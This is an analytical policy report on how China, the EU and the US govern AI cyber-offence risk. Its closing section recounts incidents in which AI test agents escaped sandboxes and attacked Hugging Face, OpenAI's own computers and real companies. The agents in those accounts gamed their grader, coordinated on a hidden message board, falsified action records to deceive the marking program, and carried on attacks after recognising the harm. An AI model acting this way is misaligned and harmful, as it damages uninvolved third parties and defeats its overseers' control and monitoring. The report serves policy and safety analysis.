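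Chinese developers had a more direct method. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, which has detailed thresholds for cyber offence: a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. Developers should predict a model's abilities before building it, assess the model before release and monitor it afterwards. This is close to the EU approach. The voluntary framework came out two months before Framework 2.0, so a Chinese example of a cyber threshold already existed when Framework 2.0 set its official levels without one.

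### Tests for generative AI services

The national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is more specific than the framework. The prefix GB/T means that it is recommended, not mandatory. In its January guide, TC260 refers organisations to this standard for advice on choosing and tracing training data, testing generated content and keeping outputs acceptable once a service is running.

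The content tests in the guide, for which it cites the standard, ask whether a service has safeguards against four kinds of output:

- illegal or harmful content
- content that confuses facts and misleads users
- untrue or inaccurate content
- content that somebody has interfered with or altered

Help with cyberattacks is not listed separately. A tester could treat malware as illegal content and check whether the chatbot refuses to write it, but that would test the safeguard, not the model's capability. The 2024 standard that CSET examined similarly emphasized content.

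*AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank, working outside the standard, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber offence. This suggests that voluntary measures had not solved the problem. It is also evidence that such a test is practical in China, so its absence from the guide seems to reflect priorities more than technical difficulty. The finding concerns safeguards, so it does not show how skilled the models were at hacking.

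### What the amended law adds

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its AI clause is in the chapter on "Support and Promotion", according to *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. The clause reaffirms China's goals of developing AI and making it safe. The newsletter describes it mainly as a policy signal that creates no binding duties for developers and does not address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

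Therefore, if a developer's new model can find flaws in a power grid's software, this clause does not require the developer to test the model, restrict access to it or report its abilities. Graded protection and the ban on intrusion tools still apply, but neither adds these requirements.

The clause may matter mainly as a basis for later rules. According to the newsletter, China is adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. A regulator that wanted to require tests of offensive capability could present them as carrying out a policy already in the Cybersecurity Law, but it would still need a rule defining the tests and the penalties.

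### Official responses in 2026

Chinese officials paid more attention to AI agents in 2026, largely because of one called OpenClaw. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that several government agencies issued warnings, set up dedicated standards and assessed the cloud platforms where people could run it. TC260 also created a working group on AI safety and made agent safety one of six priorities in its plan for the year.

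*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a Chinese report on threats from AI agents. The report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. It recommends limits on what agents may do and ways for people to intervene. It also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, on subjects that include security testing and the classification of agent applications.

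Such limits could help against both dangers. An agent that may contact only its owner's systems is of little use for attacking a supplier, whether the attack starts with a malicious customer, a hidden prompt or the agent's own attempt to finish a task. But criminals who run their own agents can remove the limits, and a standard for legitimate businesses would do little to stop them.

*AI Safety in China #26* reports that a major state-backed Chinese testing institution extended its safety benchmark to *frontier risks*, the dangers posed by the most advanced models. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) report in *AI Safety in China* that TC260 issued a third version of the framework in September 2026, replacing Framework 2.0 after only a year. In late October they also reported curbs on cyber offence at Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot. No Chinese rule appears to have required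 those curbs, and China does not seem to have adopted a binding measure in 2026 that singles out models for strong hacking ability.

The draft cybercrime law from January comes closest to a testing programme for new models, but its ban on certain tools would not create one.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* helps explain the gap. It finds that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and give less attention to catastrophic misuse. Leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, few of them will test thoroughly for offensive capability until a regulator asks them to. Some people who spoke to the society argued that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Those restrictions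 may hinder large experiments, but checking whether a chatbot refuses to write malware takes much less computing power.

### Advisory guidance or a step towards binding rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes Framework 2.0 as non-binding guidance, and the Cyberspace Administration called it a "technical document" when announcing it. Geopolitechs sees this as deliberate. In its view, the regulator did not rush to issue further binding law after its rules on generative AI, and could keep its influence through TC260's annual updates. The third version came a year after the second, which fits the prediction of annual updates.

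Sheehan and Singer also say the framework isn't binding, but they expect China to turn it into standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with NIST's framework. TC260 produced a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after Framework 1.0. Within another nine months, standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading risk.

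This record is good evidence that the framework leads to standards, but weaker evidence that binding rules on offensive capability will follow. This is because the quickest results concerned content, which has long been the main subject of China's binding AI rules. The labelling standard is mandatory, while the standard on the security of generative AI services is only recommended. In January 2026, four months after the call for drafters, TC260's guide still referred to the grading standard without a number or date.

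The national guide and baseline for graded protection are only recommended (GB/T) standards, but companies have to take them seriously because the Cybersecurity Law requires graded protection and the police inspect for it. The AI risk levels could gain the same force if a law required them, or if the regulators of banks, hospitals or power companies adopted them for their sectors, as the framework encourages. A bank might then need a risk level for an AI agent before putting it into service. For offensive capability to affect the risk level, the regulator would also have to define it as part of the level of intelligence, or add it as a fourth factor, and say how to test for it.

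## December 2025 to August 2026: a US security profile and a US test of offensive capability

While China was adding risk levels to its framework, NIST drafted a guide to help organisations protect their AI systems and withstand attackers who use AI. Six months later, President Trump ordered a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The guide and the test separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI more clearly than NIST's earlier Information Security category did, but they leave developers largely free to decide how to stop their customers from misusing a model.

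### Secure, defend and thwart

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists 106 outcomes that a good security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of data, and sorts them under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

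In the draft, NIST looks at these outcomes from three angles, which it calls focus areas. *Secure* is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers. *Defend* is about using AI in the organisation's security work, for instance to pick out real attacks from thousands of alerts. *Thwart* is about withstanding attackers who use AI to write convincing phishing emails, disguise malicious programs or run several stages of an attack.

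Each outcome has a priority in each focus area, from 1 (address first) to 3 (important but less urgent). It also has advice specific to AI or, where AI changes nothing, a note that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Megas and colleagues admit that the priorities are subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

AI-written phishing appears two columns away from prompt injection, so a security manager who has dealt with prompt injection can see that phishing is a separate problem. Both had the same tag in the 2024 list of actions.

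### One outcome in three focus areas

One of the 106 outcomes, ID.RA-01, is that an organisation identifies, validates and records vulnerabilities in its assets. It has the highest priority in all three focus areas, but the work differs in each. A hospital might apply it as follows.

| Focus area | NIST's advice | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Track the new kinds of weakness that come with AI, such as inputs crafted to mislead a model | Check whether hidden text in a referral letter can change how its AI tool ranks patients |
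| Defend | Include attacks on AI in vulnerability management and keep up with reports of AI-enabled attacks | Check whether an intruder could fool the AI that sorts its security alerts |
| Thwart | Find and fix software flaws faster, because attackers with AI may exploit them | Install a fix for its records software within days instead of waiting for the monthly update |

The first two tasks are about weaknesses in the hospital's AI. The third is about all its other software, so a hospital with no AI would still have to do it. The flaw in the records software is the same whether a person or a model finds it, but the hospital may have less time to fix it if a model does.

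Much of the advice under Thwart is about urgency. Megas and colleagues write in the advice on choosing risk responses that AI increases the risk to organisations and lets more people carry out attacks, but that the necessary controls stay the same. This fits the British evidence from later in 2026 that AI was making attacks on familiar weaknesses faster and cheaper.

### Advice for possible victims

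Megas and colleagues define Thwart as building resilience against AI-enabled attacks, so its advice is for organisations that might be attacked. The advice is to train staff to recognise fake voices and videos, pay for several layers of defence, and reconsider how much risk the organisation can tolerate. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't limit the help an attacker can get from a model.

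The profile is also meant for organisations that develop AI. If a company with a powerful coding model worked through ID.RA-01 under Thwart, it would fix the flaws in its own servers faster. But it would not have to find out whether its model could discover flaws in other people's servers, or decide which customers should have access to that ability.

The entry on suppliers recommends an up-to-date inventory of outside services, partly because a supplier may be the cause of an AI-enabled attack. A bank could use the inventory to ask its AI supplier about safeguards against misuse, but the advice covers only the inventory.

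This is a reasonable limit for a guide based on the Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organisations manage risks to themselves. The limit would matter less if NIST had finished AI 800-1, its draft guidance for developers on misuse.

The profile was also unfinished. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more online sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for consistent AI terms and concern about the profile's stability over time among the main themes of a January meeting. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and now calls AI "super intelligence" under the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

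### Mythos Preview and its restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company first gave access to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

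*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that in Anthropic's own tests the model could find flaws and also turn them into complete attacks, and that the second ability worried the company most. Many people can use a scanner that reports a possible weakness, but far fewer can turn the report into a working break-in.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the model independently, found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The later version completed a full attack on the institute's simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. The same attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, no earlier model had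 completed both of the institute's simulated networks.

Anthropic's own results were more alarming. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the model found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them. Withholding the rest was sensible while they were unpatched, but it meant that outsiders could not check much of the claim.

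Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of an advantage than it seemed to, because another company's model had similar skills, though this doesn't show that Mythos Preview was safe to release.

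The restricted period was also short, ending about two months after the announcement. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic released a public version with extra guardrails in June.

### How the release changed policy

The Trump administration took office opposed to new rules for AI developers. In late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos Preview and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that officials were considering a plan to have the Pentagon test the safety of any model used by federal, state or local government. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as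 White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

The White House also intervened in the release. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations and wanted to add another 70. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials objected on national security grounds and because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. There was no public standard by which Anthropic or anyone else could judge the objection.

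The change had other causes besides Mythos Preview. The May agreements fulfilled a promise the administration had made the previous July, and models had been improving before April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in February. The paper comes from IAPS, a policy institute that urged the government to treat Mythos Preview as a national security risk. Mythos Preview seems to have made existing testing plans more urgent, and it also narrowed them. The order Trump signed on 2 June dropped the idea of Pentagon safety tests for all government AI and focused on hacking ability.

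### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, consults other officials and then decides which models have reached that threshold.

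This decision depends on how well a model can hack, which is almost the reverse of China's graded protection, where a system's grade depends on the harm someone could do by damaging it. A translation model used by every American hospital would not be covered if it couldn't hack, even though losing it could be a disaster, while a model with few users could be covered if it was excellent at writing exploits. In practice the review may be narrower than the order allows. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the review would apply only to American developers' best models and leave out cheaper ones.

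The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure

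The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If the framework had existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the company had planned to give partners the model on 7 April, the government could have had it from 8 March. The partners would then have used it for some time before the public did. The order doesn't say how long that second period should be, though it may matter more because hospitals, banks and software companies have to do most of the repairs.

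The order also briefly addresses theft of the model. The government must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property while it has access to the model. The order's general aims include protecting American technology from theft, but it doesn't set security standards for the developer's own data centre.

Its larger omission is safeguards. The EU Code ties each risk tier to safeguards and lets a company proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. In the US, the developer of a covered model may offer the government early access. The developer doesn't have to test whether the model refuses malicious requests, monitor its customers or delay the public release, so the main benefit is time for defenders.

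The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This directive affects people who misuse a model, but not the company that supplied it.

### The limit on licensing

Section 3(c) says nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part and still release a powerful model without the NSA's approval.

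This is narrower than a general ban on licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, such as export controls. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the two months after Trump signed the June order. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks.

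De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting the government would harm them more than complying. The framework is voluntary in law, but a company that has lost 19 days of business under another law may not feel free to refuse. It also has less protection than a licence applicant normally would, because there are no published criteria for approval or refusal. The order creates no rights enforceable in court.

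### The vulnerability clearinghouse

If models find flaws much faster than people can fix them, sorting and repairing the flaws becomes the bottleneck. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for that work, with advice from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director.

The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, so that ten companies don't all scan the same piece of free software and send its few maintainers ten reports of the same flaw. It also looks for flaws itself, checks that reported ones are real, helps decide which to fix first, and distributes the fixes. Companies take part voluntarily.

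National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* dates the public launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to 14 July, 12 days after the 30-day period ended. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports by then. In August CISA introduced software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the agency's standards go on to its existing system for coordinating repairs, which Gold Eagle is meant to supplement.

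Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Their view seems about right. Removing duplicates saves maintainers time, but somebody still has to write each fix, and thousands of organisations then have to install it. A small hospital with one technician may install fixes no faster than before. To help such places, the order separately directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

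Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. According to the National Law Review, the main legal protections for sharing such information were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker, so it has to be well guarded. The NSA also has a conflict of interest that the order does not address. It helps run a programme for repairing flaws, but it also breaks into foreign networks, which unrepaired flaws make easier.

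### What existed by August

The 60 days for the benchmark and framework ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went over the finished version with companies on 4 August and that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

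| Task in the order | Due | What the public knew by early September |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July | Launched as Gold Eagle and receiving reports |
| Benchmark and threshold | 1 August | Classified |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Complete, according to the White House, but unpublished |
| Selection of trusted partners | No date of its own | Neither the names nor the criteria |

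The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see at least the framework. The official told Axios that the government had no duty to publicize something just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, which left US allies uninformed too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), published on 10 September, reports that the framework was still secret.

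The White House therefore appeared to have met its deadline, but outsiders could not check whether the framework contained what the order required, such as rules for protecting a model while the government tested it.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US already had a body that tested advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Besides the three new agreements, it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which it renegotiated under Trump.

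Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government, can take part in the tests. According to Gizmodo, CAISI also shares information about models' capabilities with the public.

CAISI has a smaller part in securing AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security in collaboration with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. But other NIST staff lead the work on the Cyber AI Profile. NIST is also writing detailed security controls for particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuned models and teams of agents. So CAISI does most of NIST's testing of what models can do, while other offices write most of its advice on protecting them.

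This division makes sense, but the offices could learn from each other. When CAISI's testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks, the people writing security controls for agents should know, because a hijacked agent could use the same skill to do more damage.

The June order gave CAISI no role of its own. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, and other officials about the benchmark and framework. The NSA decides whether a model is covered. This is the most important judgment about offensive capability, and the government gave it to an intelligence agency even though CAISI, a civilian body, had already completed more than 40 evaluations. In the same month, as worry about the misuse of Mythos was growing, the White House issued a directive to CAISI that Gizmodo described as defanging it.

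### How much has to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do well on them, or to do just badly enough to stay below the threshold. The tasks might also reveal methods that the NSA uses against foreign networks, or weaknesses in American ones. Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could have strategic value in both attack and defence. Publishing a list of covered models could also help thieves identify the weights most worth stealing. That argument is weaker when the developer has announced the model's abilities itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

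These arguments apply less well to the threshold. De Mooy points out that American export controls have long used public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied to its product without knowing how the government would examine it. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capabilities, that officials would revise over time.

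The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can look up the length of a key, whereas a model's hacking skill depends on the tools, prompts and money that testers give it. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to that skill. A public threshold would therefore be approximate and go out of date quickly, but it could still be useful. The government might say, for example, that it expects to review any model that can take over a simulated company network without human help. That would reveal very little, since AISI already publishes results on tests of this kind.

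A rough threshold would help smaller developers most. Fortune reports that they have complained about the secrecy, and they may not know whether a model they are training will be covered. They can ask the government, but this is easier for companies that already have contacts there. A threshold would also help the public judge the government's decisions, as the dispute over GPT-5.5 shows. If two companies' models have similar hacking skills and the government reviews only one, the public should be able to ask why. Without a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the decision had a sound technical basis or reflected favouritism.

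Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already work on classified projects and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would take time and money, but it would give the test some outside scrutiny without making it public. The NSA would still make the final decision and would still have an interest in seeing powerful models early.

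Semafor defends the White House differently, suggesting that there may not yet be much to hide. Nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, and the science of testing is young, so the framework may consist mostly of arrangements for giving officials access. That would be a respectable start, but it would also be a reason to publish the framework, because companies and the public might otherwise assume that the government has approved a model as safe when it has only looked at it.

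Secrecy is hardest to justify in the choice of trusted partners. Early access could give a bank or software company an advantage over its competitors as well as better security. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that others can see whether they qualify. An attacker would learn almost nothing from such criteria about how the NSA tests a model.

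## July to December 2026: AI models break into outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's tests of models' hacking skill led to real break-ins while American officials were preparing a secret test of the same skill. AI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then found that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. In August, Meta became the third major developer to report such a case (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

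### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The models that took part in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent.

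Each agent was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

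OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in total and also got into four accounts on other public services.

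The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were probably impossible, but the agents rarely gave up, and many agents looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the program to check how they had got the answers too, and they went to Hugging Face to look for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

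OpenAI puts more weight than Wijk and colleagues on agents looking for ready-made solutions. Both say the agents were trying to pass the test, and neither found that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some refused for that reason, but over 90% of a group of 533 agents that had been on the board for hours joined in.

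Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained disguised commands, all of them apparently small trials. The agents were trying to deceive the marking program, not human reviewers. This finding is less certain than the basic facts of the attack, because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI to review over a thousand very long records. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

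OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and decided the run could continue. On 5 July they found that an intruder had taken over an internal software service the agents used. They closed the known routes in and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how important the message board was, and the agents had rebuilt it by the next day.

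### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

On 19 July some of the agents also gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, using another unreleased model and material that earlier agents had left behind. They obtained credentials for several of the company's cloud services and may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. The activity set off an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

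OpenAI says this episode was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, did not contribute to it, and did not affect customers' data. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the episode, so the public account comes from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the affair a "warning shot". It blames the agents' cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also accepts that OpenAI's safeguards had gaps. The company already had a system that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from a retrospective check, so it is probably somewhat generous.

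### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins that the review found. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company announced a fourth on 9 September, which it had missed because the first search left out some runs. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

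| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one victim's credentials | No |
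| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the security company that summarised RAND's work on protecting model weights. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

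In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It had relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation. By September it thought this had been a mistake. It had restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the run with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

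Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about harm. It found no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between models, which makes these cases simpler than OpenAI's. The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first appeared, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate study of how the company uses AI in research, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

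### Why the incidents are hard to classify

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, and these cases had none. OpenAI's staff asked the agents to hack practice targets, and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. But Hugging Face couldn't have known that. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, the company wondered whether its attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or was running an open-weight one. A criminal's agents could have left much the same evidence, so a victim that has to classify an attack by intent may have to guess.

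The source of the attack and its victims are also hard to separate here, because the agents breached two AI companies, one of which had built them. The security of AI systems was therefore at issue, as it need not be when a model enters a system that nobody told it to enter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two newer dangers alongside the familiar one of stolen weights: a company's own models might hack their way out of its systems, and somebody might use its models or others to attack it. Strong barriers between systems help against all three, but checks on outsiders do little about a model that is already inside.

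Weak isolation was also part of the cause. With the misuse filters off, the sandbox was the main protection for everyone else on the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models didn't have to break out, because their internet connection was already open. Better isolation would probably have prevented the harm at both companies, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the models attacked real targets once they were online.

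Some of OpenAI's agents behaved much as if they had been prompt-injected. One had paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. The instruction came from an agent rather than a person, as it would in an ordinary prompt injection, but the weakness was similar because the model treated a stranger's message as an order. Defences against hijacking might therefore have slowed the attack, even though no outsider had hijacked the agents.

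### The Hugging Face case under each set of rules

None of the three regimes has a category designed for this case. The table gives the most likely result under each and shows how much of it is inference. The rows on China are based on the assumption that both companies operate in mainland China.

| Rule | Likely classification | Duty, and who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: cyber offence | Evidence of what the model could do for an attacker | OpenAI reassesses the risk and its safeguards | Inference |
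| EU Code: loss of control | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI reduces the risk before using the model again | Inference |
| EU Code: insider threat | The attack on OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI protects its systems from its own models | Close to the text, which includes AI models |
| EU Code: incident reporting | A serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI reports within five days | In the text, but the starting date is inference |
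| NIST: Information Security | Both kinds of risk in the category | No binding duty | Close to the text |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Loss of human control, and possibly use for cyberattack | Advice to the developer | Inference |
| China's graded protection | Damage to two separate systems | Each company protects its own system | Inference |

The EU Code applies most fully, because OpenAI signed it and it covers models before release. Its cyber offence category fits imperfectly, because it concerns models that help attackers, and no attacker asked for help in this incident. But the incident is strong evidence that the research model could provide that help, so OpenAI would have to include the incident in its next assessment of cyber offence.

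Loss of control fits the attack itself better, and OpenAI uses the same phrase for what such incidents could lead to. Under the Code, OpenAI could keep using the research model after the attack only if it found the remaining risk acceptable. It shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July and stopped training the model two days later.

The attack on OpenAI's own computers comes closest to the Code's definition of an insider threat. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, but one of the agents had tried to plant altered software in the test system, which resembles the Code's example of sabotage. The sandbox's failure would not automatically put OpenAI in breach, because the agents used unknown flaws, but the warning of 5 July would make OpenAI's position harder to defend.

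The Code also doesn't make clear when the reporting period began. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, which would make the first report due by 25 July. According to EU officials, it told the Commission before it disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. But staff had found a serious compromise of an internal service on 5 July. If that counted as a serious breach involving the model, OpenAI should have reported it by 10 July, the day before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the damage was still internal and limited then.

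The METR investigation did not cover the safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training, so a later report would have to explain the root cause. In late July, before that investigation began, METR had proposed that independent researchers examine such questions, including whether a developer's planned fixes address the real cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

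NIST's Information Security category easily covers the case, but a report filed under it would not show whether OpenAI was the source, the victim or both. A footnote places the category under misuse by humans, which is also wrong for this case. The advice is voluntary for both companies, and AI 800-1 would not apply to an accident.

In China, TC260's Framework 2.0 would probably treat the attack as a loss of human control. The framework recommends "circuit breakers", which could have stopped the agents, but only after somebody noticed them. OpenAI did not notice them until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Assigning the model a risk level would not have helped much either, because a research model under test has no ordinary use on which to base that level.

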